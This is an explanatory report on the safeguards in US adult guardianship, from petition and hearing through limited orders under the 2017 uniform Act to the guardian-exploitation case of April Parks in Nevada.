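# Procedural safeguards on guardians: independent appointment, periodic review and termination

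## What guardianship is and why it needs procedure

Adult guardianship is a legal arrangement in which a court takes away an adult's power to make some or all decisions about money, health or daily life and gives it to a guardian, for the adult's protection. The court must first find that the adult cannot make those decisions. The guardian may be a relative, a friend, a paid professional or a public agency. Lawyers have long called the adult the ward, but many recent statutes say "adult subject to guardianship", and *Beyond Guardianship* (2018), a National Council on Disability report, avoids "ward" as stigmatising.

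The person who asks the court for a guardian is the petitioner. Parents petition when a child with an intellectual disability turns 18, and grown children petition when a parent's dementia becomes dangerous. Hospitals sometimes petition because they want to discharge a patient to a nursing home. In the United States, guardianship is a matter of state law, and the terms vary by state. In many states, a conservator is a guardian for money and property only. California uses "conservator" for any guardian of an adult, and Louisiana uses "curator", according to the Department of Justice guide *Guardianship*.

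A plenary order transfers all the decisions that the law allows a court to transfer. A limited order transfers only the decisions it lists and leaves the rest with the ward. For example, someone who understands medical advice but forgets to pay bills might lose control of their property but keep control of their medical treatment. Courts can also remove some rights that nobody then exercises for the ward, including the rights to marry, vote and drive. In many states, a guardian needs a further court order before committing the ward to an institution or consenting to the ward's sterilisation.

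Because guardianship removes so many rights, courts are supposed to treat it as a last resort and first look for a less restrictive alternative, meaning any help that meets the need while removing fewer rights. One is a power of attorney, by which a person chooses an agent in advance. Another is supported decision-making, in which the adult makes the decision with help from supporters they choose.

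### Three errors

Courts can make three kinds of mistakes with this power, and most of the procedure around it exists to prevent them.

A court may appoint a guardian for someone who doesn't need one. Tod Porterfield, an 83-year-old farmer in Indiana, ended up in a nursing home under guardianship because a petition said he had Alzheimer's disease. The claim came from a social worker at a hospital where he had gone with stomach trouble. Porterfield told reporters for *Guardianship* (1987), an Associated Press series on elderly wards, that no doctor had ever diagnosed him with the disease. He eventually had the guardianship overturned.

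A court may also appoint a bad guardian or keep one in place. In Pittsburgh, an accountant served as guardian to an 82-year-old woman who had about $162,000, and he spent all but about $5,800 of it in 22 months. The Associated Press reported that his accounts included a $24,175 fee for himself and a $20,000 commission for putting $45,000 of her money into his own business venture. The court ordered him to repay $123,000.

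A guardianship may also outlast the need for it. Minnie Monoff, 82, recovered from a stroke, went home and wanted to manage her own affairs again. Her guardian, a friend, obtained an emergency order, and the county sheriff took Monoff to a nursing home. Her court-appointed lawyer had waived the hearing without speaking to her. The guardian said she acted because Monoff had locked herself in her house, which Monoff said she had done out of anger at the guardianship. Monoff got out after five weeks of pleading.

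A safeguard against one of these errors can be useless against another. A proper medical examination before the first hearing would have saved Porterfield, but it would not have helped the woman in Pittsburgh, who may well have needed a guardian, though a different one.

### One case from petition to termination

The National Center on Elder Abuse's *Anatomy of a Guardianship* uses an invented case to show where each protection applies. Gloria is an 86-year-old widow with heart failure and dementia. She lives with her son Felipe, who is unemployed and drinks heavily. Her daughter Sonia visits from another state and finds Gloria malnourished and confused, with bills unpaid and a bank card missing. Sonia angrily files for guardianship.

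Sonia's petition must state why Gloria needs a guardian, offer evidence and propose someone for the job. The court must consider less restrictive alternatives before granting it. If Gloria once gave Sonia a power of attorney, Sonia may be able to deal with the bills and Felipe without a guardianship. These requirements protect against needless appointments, since people file petitions because of family quarrels as well as need.

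Gloria must then receive notice, typically 14 days before the hearing, that she could lose rights. Without it, she cannot use any of the later protections. Virginia requires the notice to be in at least 14-point type, with a warning in bold capitals. In Florida, the court appoints a lawyer as soon as someone files the petition, and the lawyer has 24 hours to visit the adult, read the petition to her and explain it.

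In many courts, an investigator called the court visitor then interviews the adult and reports to the judge before the hearing. The visitor asks what Gloria can do, what she wants and whether Sonia is suitable. This helps prevent both unsuitable guardians and unnecessary guardianships, but only if the visitor is independent. In Oregon, the Associated Press found visitors who were secretaries to the petitioner's attorney.

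Gloria's lawyer may act as client-directed counsel, arguing for what she wants even if the lawyer thinks it unwise. If the state allows it, the lawyer may instead act as guardian ad litem, a person appointed for the one proceeding to tell the court what would serve her interests. There may then be nobody at the hearing to argue Gloria's side, which makes a needless guardianship easier to obtain.

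Courts generally ask whether the adult has a disabling condition and whether it leaves her unable to manage her personal or financial affairs. A diagnosis addresses only the first question. Gloria may have mild dementia and still manage with direct deposit, medication reminders and Sonia's help. Doctors and psychologists advise the court, but incapacity is a legal finding that the judge makes.

At the hearing, each side may present evidence and question the other's witnesses. If nobody contests the petition, the hearing can be short. The judge may dismiss the petition, grant fewer powers than Sonia asked for, or choose a different guardian. Limiting the order helps prevent Gloria from losing rights unnecessarily. If she only needs help with money, for example, she can keep the right to choose her friends.

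Most lawsuits end with the judgment. Teaster, Wood and colleagues (2023) point out in *Environmental Scan of Guardianship Abuse and Fraud* that a guardianship case only begins with the appointment, and that judges in some places have an incentive to close cases quickly. The stages after the appointment are mainly meant to deal with bad guardians. Sonia files an inventory of what Gloria owns, then yearly accounts, and usually a report on Gloria's welfare. The court may require a bond, a form of insurance that repays the ward if the guardian loses or steals money. Someone at the court then has to read and check the filings and act on them, if necessary by fining or removing Sonia.

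A court can do all of that well and still leave a guardianship in place after the need for it has ended, because honest accounts don't show whether Gloria has recovered. Finding that out takes periodic review, which is a new decision at set intervals on whether she still needs a guardian. The last stage is termination, which usually happens because the ward dies. Sonia's death would not end the guardianship, since the court would appoint a successor. A court can also end a guardianship by restoration, which means returning some or all of the ward's rights, but this is rare.

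### How much procedure is due

Each of these steps takes money and time, so somebody has to decide how many a person is owed. The Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids states to take liberty or property without "due process of law". The usual test for what that requires comes from *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 Supreme Court case. The government had stopped George Eldridge's disability benefits after a review on paper and offered him a hearing only afterwards. The Court held that this was enough after weighing three factors: the private interest at stake; the risk of error under the existing procedure, together with the probable value of any added safeguard; and the government's interest, including the added safeguard's cost and administrative burden.

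Guardianship differs from Eldridge's benefits on the first two factors. Eldridge stood to lose payments, and the government would have paid him the arrears if he had won later. A ward can lose the choice of where to live, whom to see and what treatment to accept, and winning later does not restore a house that the guardian has sold. The Court was also reassured in 1976 because benefit decisions rested on standard reports by medical specialists, but guardianship courts have often had much less evidence. In the 1980s, a Rhode Island court placed a woman under guardianship based on one handwritten line from a doctor.

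Judges in that decade objected to the cost. A probate judge in Providence told the Associated Press that he had no support staff, no welfare workers and no money. A commissioner in Phoenix received papers on 60 guardianships a day and audited 12 cases a year. William Nast, counsel to a Pennsylvania legislative commission, objected on principle, asking who would guard the person guarding the guardian. His question about infinite regress is fair, but it is a weak argument against a first layer of checking. California had begun paying for court investigators in 1981, and they had caught conservators using wards' money to start businesses. The ward's estate may also have to pay for the lawyers, so procedure can reduce the property it protects.

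The standard of proof is one safeguard that costs the public almost nothing. In ordinary civil cases, a claim succeeds if it is more likely true than not. Most states require clear and convincing evidence for guardianship, which is a higher standard than the ordinary civil one but lower than the criminal standard of proof beyond a reasonable doubt. New Hampshire uses the criminal standard, and some states still use the ordinary civil one.

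The standard of proof is higher because the two possible mistakes at the hearing do unequal harm. Suppose that a needless guardianship does three times as much harm as wrongly refusing one. To minimize expected harm, a judge should then appoint a guardian only if the chance that the adult needs one is above three in four, the point at which the two risks balance (3 × ¼ = 1 × ¾). If the harms were equal, the threshold would be one half, the ordinary civil standard. Courts do not put a number on "clear and convincing", but the Supreme Court reasoned along these lines in *Addington v. Texas* (1979), when it required that standard for commitment to a mental hospital. The higher standard means that some people who need a guardian will go without one, and it protects adults only if someone tests the evidence.

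### What reporters found in 1987

Little was known about how often anyone tested the case for guardianship until the Associated Press sent reporters to courthouses in all 50 states and the District of Columbia to read more than 2,200 randomly chosen guardianship files, some dating back to 1980. In 44 per cent of the cases, the proposed ward had no lawyer. A quarter of the files had no record of a hearing, and about a third contained no medical evidence. Judges approved 97 per cent of the petitions, according to *Computer Analysis Yields Portrait of Elderly Wards*, the Los Angeles Times' summary of the data.

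Oversight after appointment was no better. Laws in 45 states required regular accounts of the ward's money, yet accounts were missing or incomplete in 48 per cent of the files. Only 16 per cent of the files held any report on the ward's condition, and 13 per cent held nothing after the guardianship order. Only 17 states required courts to check regularly on a ward's status.

Having a lawyer did not always help. Dennis Koson, a forensic psychiatrist, looked at 200 cases in Broward County, Florida, and found that 90 per cent of the time, court-appointed lawyers told judges that no hearing was necessary. In 44 per cent of the cases, the ward's lawyer also sat on the committee that judged the ward's competence.

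A 97 per cent approval rate proves little by itself, because families may mostly petition when the need is plain. A missing account shows that the court could not have known about a theft, not that one occurred, and the reporters wrote that most guardians were dedicated and caring. The attendance figures are hard to reconcile. The main article has 49 per cent of wards absent from their hearings, while the data summary has only 8 per cent of files recording that the ward came, presumably because most files did not record attendance either way. The investigation did establish that courts were skipping the steps by which they could have noticed a mistake. Safeguards have been missing more recently too. A 2024 study in Maine, cited in the National Coalition for a Civil Right to Counsel's *2025-2026 Right to Counsel in Guardianship Cases Overview*, found that courts had appointed no lawyer for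 75 per cent of the adults facing guardianship there between 2019 and 2021.

Reform came quickly after the series. According to the National Center for State Courts' *Guardianship Basics*, the House Committee on Aging held a hearing, the American Bar Association sponsored the 1988 national symposium known as the Wingspread conference, and state legislatures across the country responded. National conferences followed in 2001, 2011 and 2021.

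### How many guardianships there are

The National Center for State Courts, a research body serving the courts, estimated in 2016 that the United States had 1.3 million open guardianship cases. This is the figure usually cited. Teaster and colleagues call it the best available and say it is based on "varying reports by selected states".

An earlier estimate shows how uncertain such numbers are. Uekert and Van Duizend, in *Adult Guardianships* (2011), found only four jurisdictions that could separate open adult cases from the rest: Arkansas, Ohio, Vermont and the District of Columbia. Their rates ranged from 362 to 1,440 per 100,000 adults. Applying the average rate of 664 nationwide gave an estimate of 1.5 million cases, but they acknowledged that the true number could be anywhere from under 1 million to over 3 million.

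Guardianships are hard to count, partly because of how courts keep records. Many courts count guardianships together with the estates of dead people, or adults together with children. Some computer systems leave out cases opened before the system existed. Other counts may be too high. In 1987, an Idaho clerk and a reporter pulled 12 bare files and found that all 12 wards were dead and nobody had closed their cases. In the survey by Teaster and colleagues, officials in at least 14 states said they could readily produce a total, which was a recent advance. None of the state experts interviewed for the survey could say how often abuse by guardians had been confirmed.

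Repetition has made the number look firmer than it is. The U.S. Senate bill *Guardianship Bill of Rights Act of 2026* (2026) lists "at least 1,300,000 people" among its findings, although the estimate was never a minimum. The lack of counts of removals, reviews and restorations is the larger gap, because without them nobody can tell how common any of the three errors is or whether a given reform has made it rarer.

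### Rights after the appointment

Reformers since the 1980s have worked mostly on the first hearing. In *Introducing the New Bill of Rights for Adults with a Guardian* (2025), Sally Balch Hurme, chair of the National Guardianship Network, writes that most states now have laws on notice, counsel and the hearing, but that state laws are "largely silent" on the ward's rights once a guardian is in place. The network, a group of organisations that promotes better guardianship, addresses this gap with a model text, the *Bill of Rights for Adults Who Have a Guardian* (2022), which Hurme presented to a wider public in October 2025.

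The drafters sorted rights into three tiers. The ward always keeps the 21 rights in the top tier, including the right to attend every hearing, to complain to the court and to have "a lawyer who advocates for the outcome you want". A court may restrict the rights in the second tier, such as voting, travel and contact with other people, but may not hand them to the guardian. It may give the guardian the rights in the third tier, which include medical consent, choice of home and control of money. For both lower tiers, the drafters require due process and a decision consistent with the ward's preferences and values.

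The model has no force until a legislature or court adopts it. The American Bar Association urged lawmakers to do so in August 2023, and New Mexico's Supreme Court became the first to issue a version, in April 2025. *Reviewing State Laws that Protect the Rights of Adults with a Guardian* (Hurme, 2026) counts ten other states that already had some law on rights after appointment. New Mexico's plain-language version, the *Bill of Rights for Adults Who Have a Guardian* (New Mexico Supreme Court, 2025), refers only to "a lawyer" where the model calls for an advocate for the ward's chosen outcome, and it adds the ward's right to choose who evaluates his or her abilities.

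The model gives the ward a right to ask the court to review whether the guardianship is still needed. The court does not have to hold a review unless asked, so a ward who does not know about the right, or cannot get a request past the guardian, is in much the same position as Minnie Monoff was.

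## Limited orders: the American Uniform Act of 2017

The more rights a court takes away at the first hearing, the more the ward has to win back. Every American state lets judges make limited orders. Kohn and English, in *Protective Orders and Limited Guardianships* (2022), trace the idea to lawsuits of the 1960s and 1970s over commitment to mental hospitals, in which courts held that a state should protect people by the least restrictive means available. Lawyers then argued that guardianship took away similar liberties and needed the same rule. Idaho passed what appears to have been the first limited guardianship statute in 1976. More than forty states had one by 1987, but judges mostly went on making plenary orders.

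The Uniform Guardianship, Conservatorship, and Other Protective Arrangements Act is an attempt to change that. The Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model laws for states, approved it in 2017, but it is law only in states that adopt it. David English, a law professor in Missouri, chaired the drafting committee, and Nina Kohn, a law professor at Syracuse, was its reporter, so their article is the designers' account of why the Act should work. Under the Act, the court decides separately whether an adult needs a guardian for personal decisions and a conservator for money and property.

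### How often judges make plenary orders

There is no national figure for the share of guardianships that are limited. A U.S. Senate committee reported in 2018 that few states seemed able to record how much authority each guardian had. Kohn and English rely on two local studies. A 2014 survey of 4,000 files in ten Iowa counties found that limited orders made up 1 per cent of adult guardianships and 2 per cent of adult conservatorships. In the District of Columbia, a study of people with intellectual and developmental disabilities found that at least 84 per cent of the guardianships granted from 2015 to 2017 were plenary and permanent. The rest were either limited or temporary, so limited orders made up 16 per cent at most.

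Kohn and English think the Iowa figures show that judges took too much decision-making power from wards. A high share of plenary orders doesn't show this by itself, since someone in the last stages of dementia may need one. But dementia accounted for only 10 per cent of the Iowa appointments and intellectual disability for 62 per cent, and people with intellectual disabilities can generally make at least some decisions with support. This is an inference about a group, since nobody re-examined the individual wards. Still, the 1 per cent rate of limited orders is hard to explain otherwise, because the judges could have been right only if nearly every ward in those counties was incapable of every decision that Iowa lets a court transfer.

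Schools may be part of the reason. Many seem to suggest guardianship when a pupil with a disability approaches 18, so that somebody can consent to the pupil staying in school. Kohn and English point out that a guardian with power only over schooling, appointed only until it ended, would be enough.

### Why a preference for limited orders fails

Kohn and English's main explanation is that limited orders take more work to request. In most states, a petitioner who wants a plenary order can ask for all the powers available under state law, while one who wants a limited order has to list the powers. Under Montana's statute, a petition for a limited guardianship must specify the powers sought and how long they should last, but a petition for a plenary guardianship need only give its expected length.

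The judge has the same choice at the end of the case. A plenary order can grant every power in one sentence, while a limited order has to list the powers granted, which takes time and may leave out one the guardian turns out to need. A law that merely tells judges to prefer limited orders doesn't remove these drawbacks, so a worried family and a busy judge can end up with a plenary order even when both mean well.

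The Act keeps the rule against unnecessary plenary orders and makes plenary orders more work to request and to grant. The Commission's 1997 model already imposed part of this work by requiring anyone seeking a plenary order to explain why a limited one would not be enough. Hawaii, for example, adopted that model in 2004. Kohn and English give no figures on whether petitioners in such states asked for narrower orders, though those figures would have been the obvious test of their argument.

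### The test for appointment

The petitioner must prove the case for appointing a guardian or conservator for an adult by clear and convincing evidence. Kansas has adopted the Act's tests, which the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Uniform Adult Guardianship and Protective Proceedings Jurisdiction Act* (2025) sets out. A court may appoint a guardian only if it finds both of the following:

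- The adult cannot meet essential requirements for physical health, safety or self-care, because he or she cannot receive and evaluate information or make or communicate decisions, even with suitable services, technology or supported decision-making.
- No protective arrangement or other less restrictive alternative would meet the adult's needs.

To appoint a conservator, the court must find that a similar limitation leaves the adult unable to manage money or property, even with help. It must also find that the appointment is necessary to prevent harm or a significant loss of property, or to provide for the adult or the adult's dependants. As with guardianship, it must rule out less restrictive alternatives.

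An adult who can cope with help therefore does not meet the first condition, and an adult who can't cope even with help still gets no guardian if a less restrictive option would meet the need. The Act's list of such options includes powers of attorney, supported decision-making, technological help and a representative payee, who receives someone's benefits and spends them on that person's behalf. The Hawaii Legislature's *Relating to the Uniform Guardianship, Conservatorship, and Other Protective Arrangements Act* (2023), a bill to adopt the Act, reproduces the list.

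If the adult meets the test, the court may grant only the powers that the adult's demonstrated needs and limitations make necessary. It may not add powers for needs expected later. Even if a judge expects an adult with Alzheimer's disease to need more help within two years, the judge must write the order for her needs at the time of the hearing.

### From the petition to the order

The petition must state whether the petitioner wants a plenary order, a limited order or a protective arrangement. It must list the less restrictive alternatives tried or considered, justify any failure to try them, and explain why they would not be enough. A petition for a plenary order must also explain why neither a limited order nor a protective arrangement would meet the need. The Act includes a model petition form, which makes it easier for a family without a lawyer to request a limited order or a protective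 arrangement.

The petitioner must also name anyone who has routinely helped the adult make decisions in the past six months, and that person receives notice of the hearing. A neighbour who goes through the post with the adult every week may know more about the adult's abilities than a son who lives three hours away, and without this rule the judge might never hear of the neighbour.

The court visitor's report must sort tasks into those the adult can manage alone or with existing help, those the adult could manage with more help, and those the adult cannot manage. Only the last group can justify giving powers to a guardian. The court cannot hold the hearing without the adult except in very rare circumstances, and it may have to move the hearing to the adult's home or care facility.

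A plenary order, unlike a limited one, must also contain specific findings that support the conclusion that a limited order would not meet the adult's functional needs. To remove the right to vote or to marry, even in a plenary order, the judge must make a specific finding on why the adult should lose that right. A guardian needs specific permission from the court to cut off the adult's contact with other people for an extended period. The court cannot remove the adult's right to challenge the guardianship or its terms, or the right to seek a lawyer in order to do so.

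None of this abolishes plenary orders. The 2021 national conference asked states to abolish them and to require an order fitted to the person in every case. Kohn and English suggest that a state could do this by requiring a separate finding for each power the guardian receives. The judge would then have to write out a plenary order power by power, so it would no longer be a shortcut.

### Single-issue orders

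Some adults need help with only one decision, such as whether to have an operation. The Act lets a court make that decision itself through a protective arrangement, an order on a particular matter that does not appoint a guardian or conservator. The court can approve or refuse a medical treatment, direct a move to a specified home, arrange visits, or keep away someone whose access puts the adult at serious risk. It can also order the sale of property, set up a trust or approve a contract. If somebody has to carry out the order, the court can appoint a master, whose authority covers only that task.

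The financial version dates from 1969, when the Commission's model probate code first let courts approve single transactions without appointing a conservator. Few reported cases mention it. Practice guides and English's conversations with lawyers suggest that lawyers use it mostly to put lawsuit settlements and inheritances into trusts, so that a disabled person can keep receiving Medicaid or other means-tested benefits. The 2017 Act extends the idea to personal decisions. It also lets the judge make a single-issue order even when the petitioner asked for a guardian.

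The adult gets much the same protection before a single-issue order as before a guardianship. The court must find the same degree of incapacity, appoint a visitor and a lawyer, and obtain a professional evaluation, and the adult must attend the hearing. The order saves the court work afterwards, because a completed transaction needs no further monitoring, while a guardianship brings years of reports that the court has to read. Kohn and English think these orders may be the Act's most important contribution because the option that takes fewer rights from the adult is also less work for the court.

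Limited orders could also replace some emergency guardianships. A hospital that needs consent to one treatment would have to show that nothing less restrictive would meet the patient's need. It would not have to prove that substantial harm was likely without an order, as it would for an emergency guardian.

### What Ruth would lose

An invented case shows how the three kinds of order differ. Ruth is 78 and lives alone. In the past year she has missed several bills and lost $15,000 to a caller who claimed to be from her bank. She has $90,000 left in savings, an income of $2,400 a month and monthly bills of $1,400. She cooks, keeps the house clean, takes her medicine and wants to stay where she is. Her daughter Miriam asks the court to make her both guardian and conservator, with every power available.

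The request for a guardian should fail at the first condition because Ruth looks after her own health and safety. Being bad with money is not a reason to let someone else choose her home or her doctor.

The request for a conservator is harder to decide. Plenty of capable people fall for telephone frauds, so one loss is weak evidence of incapacity. But suppose a psychologist finds that Ruth can no longer tell a false story about her money from a true one, even after someone explains the difference. The judge must then look at the alternatives. Automatic payments would cover the bills, and a power of attorney would let Miriam watch the accounts if Ruth understood it and agreed to sign. Ruth would still have the power to move her money, however, so she could send her savings to the next caller. The judge could reasonably conclude that some kind of order is necessary.

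Under a limited order, a conservator might take control of the savings and pay the bills, leaving Ruth the other $1,000 a month to spend as she likes. Under a single-issue order, the judge might have a master place the savings in a trust for her future care and house repairs, arrange for the bank to pay the bills, and then leave the case.

| | Plenary orders | Limited conservatorship | Single-issue order |
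|---|---|---|---|
| Home and medical care | Miriam decides | Ruth decides | Ruth decides |
| $90,000 in savings | Miriam controls it | A conservator controls it | A trustee controls it, on terms the judge approved |
| $1,400 a month in bills | Miriam pays them | The conservator pays them | The bank pays them automatically |
| Remaining $1,000 a month | Miriam controls it | Ruth spends it | Ruth spends it |
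| What Ruth could still send to a fraudster | Only cash that Miriam gives her | The money in her spending account | The money in her current account |
| Court supervision afterwards | Regular reports on Ruth and her money | Regular reports on her money | None, unless the judge orders it |

The plenary orders protect Ruth's savings no better than the limited one does. They do protect the last $1,000 a month, but they also make her ask her daughter for grocery money and let her daughter choose where she lives. Kohn and English suggest that the court's form include a blank for the amount the ward will continue to control, such as Ruth's $1,000, so that a judge who means to leave the ward nothing has to write a zero.

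The choice between the limited order and the single-issue order is closer. Ruth keeps roughly the same freedom under both. The single-issue order spares her an open-ended conservatorship, but it can't deal with anything the judge did not foresee, such as an inheritance next year, and the court won't check what the trustee does. The limited order seems better if her finances are likely to change, and the single-issue order if they are simple.

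A single-issue order isn't always the mildest choice, though. The Kansas Judicial Council, which advises that state's legislature on court procedure, gives admission to a nursing home and the sale of a house as examples of such orders in *Proposed Legislation to enact the Uniform Adult Guardianship and Protective Proceedings Jurisdiction* (2024). Either would be a greater loss to Ruth than ten years under a limited conservatorship. Both are difficult to undo, and the court receives no later report that might show the decision was a mistake.

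### The trouble with coming back to court

Many judges regard plenary orders as more efficient than limited ones. If Ruth has a progressive dementia, she may need help with her medicine next year and with her housing the year after. Each time a limited order had to be expanded, someone would have to file a petition, the court would have to schedule a hearing, and Ruth might have to pay the lawyers from her savings. Kohn and English accept that this concern will persist. They describe the extra findings required for a plenary order as a "speed bump", which slows judges down but does not stop them from granting one.

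A hypothetical example illustrates when requiring findings for a plenary order might be enough to make a judge choose a limited one. Suppose that a limited order takes 20 minutes longer to write than a plenary one, and that a later hearing to widen it takes three hours. If half of these cases come back once, the limited order takes an average of 20 + ½ × 180 = 110 extra minutes, so a judge who cared only about time would choose it only if the findings for a plenary order took longer than that. If one case in twenty comes back, the average is 20 + 1/20 × 180 = 29 extra minutes, and even fairly modest findings would make the limited order quicker.

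The Act's incentives should therefore work better for people with stable disabilities than for people whose abilities are declining. If Iowa is typical, this limits the Act less, because most wards there had intellectual disabilities.

For people like Ruth, the Act relies on its flat rule against granting powers for future needs. A second hearing is expensive because someone has to produce new evidence that Ruth can no longer make a particular decision. Without that evidence, though, she would lose the right to choose her home because of a prediction, years before she lost the ability to choose, and she might die before the prediction came true. A plenary order avoids the expense of returning to court by taking away rights that Ruth can still exercise.

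Courts can also make limited orders easier to draft. Kohn and English recommend fill-in-the-blank orders, and Lawrence Frolik, another law professor, proposed a set of standard limited orders in 2002. A standard order for "savings and bills only" would suit Ruth and many other people.

Kohn and English mention anecdotal evidence that banks and hospitals sometimes question a limited guardian's authority because their staff don't know what a limited guardianship is. Under the Act, the certificate a guardian shows third parties must state any limits on the guardian's powers. A bank clerk can then see what Ruth's conservator may not do, though the stated limits may also make a nervous clerk more likely to refuse the conservator's requests.

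### Which states have adopted it

Maine and Washington adopted the Act first. Kansas followed in 2025, and its version replaced the state's old guardianship law on 1 January 2026. Idaho is the latest. Its Senate passed the Act 32–0 and its House 68–0, according to LegiScan's *ID S1240* (2026), and it takes effect there on 1 January 2027. Alaska's legislature also had a bill before it in 2025, according to Pinski's *Guardianship and Conservatorship Reform in Montana* (2025), and Montana was considering reform too.

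Adoption has been slow, with four states in nine years, but legislatures have usually enacted parts of these models rather than the whole. *New Uniform Act Boosts Guardianship Reform* (2020), an overview for the National Center on Elder Abuse, reports that seven states adopted the 1997 model in full and many more adopted particular provisions.

Adopting states have also altered the text. Kansas kept the tests for appointment and the protective arrangements but relaxed some of the related procedures. The model requires a visitor in every adult guardianship case, but a Kansas judge may choose whether to appoint one, called a "court liaison". Kansas requires a plan of care only if the court orders it or the ward wants one, whereas the model requires an individual plan for each ward. These changes matter because a judge can write a narrow order only if someone has told the court what the adult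 can do. Kansas partly makes up for them by requiring a professional examination of the adult's abilities once there is a basic case for a guardian.

After talks with disability, anti-abortion and Catholic groups, the Kansas Judicial Council's committee recommended new, stricter safeguards for when a guardian wants to withhold or withdraw life-sustaining treatment. The court would have to appoint a lawyer for the ward, hold a hearing within 72 hours and find clear and convincing evidence that the legal conditions were met.

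Idaho's lawmakers received an earlier version of the bill in 2024, after four years of study. According to the Idaho Legislature's *Statement of Purpose*, that bill would keep several local procedures that were working well. The version that passed in 2026 also changed the role of court-appointed lawyers, who must now argue for what the adult wants, as the National Coalition for a Civil Right to Counsel reported in *Enacted UGCOPA Act clarifies guardianship counsel is client-directed* (2026).

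Colorado legislators have tried three times to adopt the Act. In 2024, legislative staff estimated that the whole Act would cost $2,548,335 and require 17.1 full-time posts in its first year, in the Colorado General Assembly's *SB24-136 JBC Staff Analysis* (2024). The sponsor proposed delaying the start by two years, which would have postponed the expense. The Senate passed the bill 35 to 0 on 2 May, and the House Finance Committee shelved it two days later, according to FastDemocracy's *Uniform Guardianship & Conservatorship Act* (2024). A second bill failed in a Senate committee in April 2025.

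The third bill, HB26-1100, began as another attempt to replace Colorado's law with parts of the Act. Disability organisations spoke in favour of it at a hearing in April 2026, and two counties asked for amendments, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for HB26-1100* (2026). The governor signed a narrower version on 29 May. It contains only a bill of rights for wards and some new duties for guardians, including giving the ward 30 days' notice before a permanent move to a nursing home, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Guardianship for Incapacitated Adults* (2026).

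The state's courts and legislative staff disagreed about the cost of even the reduced bill. The courts expected it to cost $1,573,454 in the first year, because wards who knew their rights would ask for lawyers and take a fuller part in hearings. Legislative staff assumed in a fiscal note (Colorado General Assembly, 2026) that listing the rights would add little to the time spent on hearings. The new law requires the courts to report on its actual cost in November 2027 and again a year later.

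## Independent appointment: private guardians in Clark County, Nevada

A limited order restricts what a guardian may do, but the court still has to choose the guardian, and the choice is riskier when the candidate earns a living from the work. April Parks owned a business called A Private Professional Guardian in Clark County, which includes Las Vegas. She often had between 50 and 100 wards at a time, and she went to prison for exploiting them. A court had appointed her as their guardian, so a judge's approval was not enough to make the appointments independent.

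### How Parks obtained wards

In 2013, Rudy and Rennie North were in their seventies and living at home, with a few hours of help each day and a daughter ten miles away. Parks came to the door, said she had a court order to remove them, and threatened to call the police if they refused. Rachel Aviv, who investigated the case for The New Yorker, gave this account in a radio interview, On the Media's *Elderly People, Stripped of Their Rights*. Parks moved the couple to an assisted living facility. She and her staff then inventoried their belongings and sold as many of the valuables as they could, according to the Las Vegas radio station KNPR (2019).

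Parks told a local television station, KTNV, that a hospice company had referred the Norths to her because it feared they could no longer care for themselves. In the interview, which the campaign group NASGA (2015) reposted, she said there had been "lots of concerns" about their health and agreed that she had given them no choice about leaving. They may have needed more help, but they had a daughter nearby, and more hours of home care would have been an obvious thing to try first.

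The business grew through referrals like this one. Aviv said that Parks advertised to lawyers with elderly clients and to rehabilitation centres to "generate client leads". A social worker might have a patient who was belligerent, skipped his medicine or left his bills unpaid, and the staff could deal with a guardian instead of the patient. The people who reported that someone needed a guardian therefore sometimes had their own reasons for wanting one.

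Parks then had to show the court that the person lacked capacity. According to KTNV's *Guardianship crimes occurred in courtroom*, some of the medical records she used were fraudulent, and the court accepted them.

The adult might not learn of the case until after the court has ruled, because a court can decide an urgent petition *ex parte*, meaning without first notifying the other side. Aviv described a local woman who read the files of another private guardian in the county and repeatedly found orders he had obtained this way. According to KNPR, the Norths were among the people who did not know that a court was considering guardianship.

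Jon Norheim, a hearing commissioner, handled many of the county's adult cases under the supervision of Charles Hoskin, a family court judge. It seemed to Aviv that judges had got used to guardians they saw often and were rubber-stamping their petitions. When relatives came to court to object or offer to serve as guardians, court papers often described them as being after their parents' money.

One family stopped Parks early. In testimony transcribed by the Nevada Supreme Court (2015), Brenda Ralphs said Parks had warned that the police would handcuff Ralphs's aunt if the aunt refused to go to a nursing home. Ralphs took her aunt to a neurologist the day after the second hearing. The aunt never went to the nursing home, and after the guardianship ended she lived alone in her condo and kept her own accounts. This is one niece's recollection, but it suggests how much could depend on a quick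 opinion from a doctor the guardian had not chosen.

After the Norths had waited about 22 months, Norheim took Parks off their case in May 2015 and made their daughter the guardian instead (Bauman, 2015, *Couple liberated from guardianship system*). By then most of their money and possessions were gone.

### The charges and the sentence

In March 2017, a grand jury charged Parks with 212 felonies and accused her and her business partner, Mark Simmons, of stealing about $559,000 from 150 people between 2011 and 2016. The Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Grand jury indicts Nevada guardian on more than 200 charges* lists the counts against her:

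- 74 of filing false documents
- 58 of perjury
- 42 of theft
- 37 of exploiting an older or vulnerable person
- 1 of racketeering

False filings and perjury make up 132 of the 212 counts, or 62 per cent. The court relied on Parks's own word for much of what it knew about her wards.

The thefts were mostly small, averaging about $3,700 per victim. Prosecutors said that Parks stole by overbilling for things such as court filings and visits to the bank. Aviv gave the example of charging for two hours with a ward after spending 15 minutes.

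According to the indictment, the Norths lost $1,300 to overbilling. Rudy North told the Associated Press (2018) that the guardianship had cost him more than $1 million in assets. Nobody seems to have tested his figure, but part of the gap arises because a guardian with power over both property and person can lawfully sell the ward's property and move the ward out of the house. A criminal court can punish a guardian for padding her bills without deciding whether the ward needed her.

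In November 2018, Parks entered an Alford plea to charges of exploitation, theft and perjury, conceding that prosecutors could prove their case. In January 2019, a judge sentenced her to between 16 and 40 years in prison and ordered almost $560,000 in restitution, according to the Las Vegas Sun. Simmons received 7 to 18 years, and Parks's husband 2 to 5. Parks's lawyer cooperated with prosecutors and pleaded guilty to one count of exploitation.

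Parks told the judge that she "never intended harm" and that things had got ahead of her business. Even if that were true, the appointments would have been unsafe, because the procedure worked the same way whether a guardian was dishonest or well-meaning but mistaken about who needed her.

### Four roles

Appointing a guardian involves four roles: alleging that the adult needs a guardian, assessing the adult's capacity, deciding the case, and receiving the guardian's powers. Even when four different people hold these roles, they may fail to check one another if each relies on what another has said.

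| Role | Who held it in Parks's cases | What that person relied on |
|---|---|---|
| Alleging need | Parks, often after a referral | Staff who might find a guardian easier to deal with than the patient |
| Assessing capacity | Whoever signed the medical papers | Parks presented the papers to the court, and some were fraudulent |
| Deciding | A hearing commissioner or judge | Parks's papers, usually with no lawyer for the adult |
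| Receiving the power | Parks, who charged the ward for her time | The court's approval |

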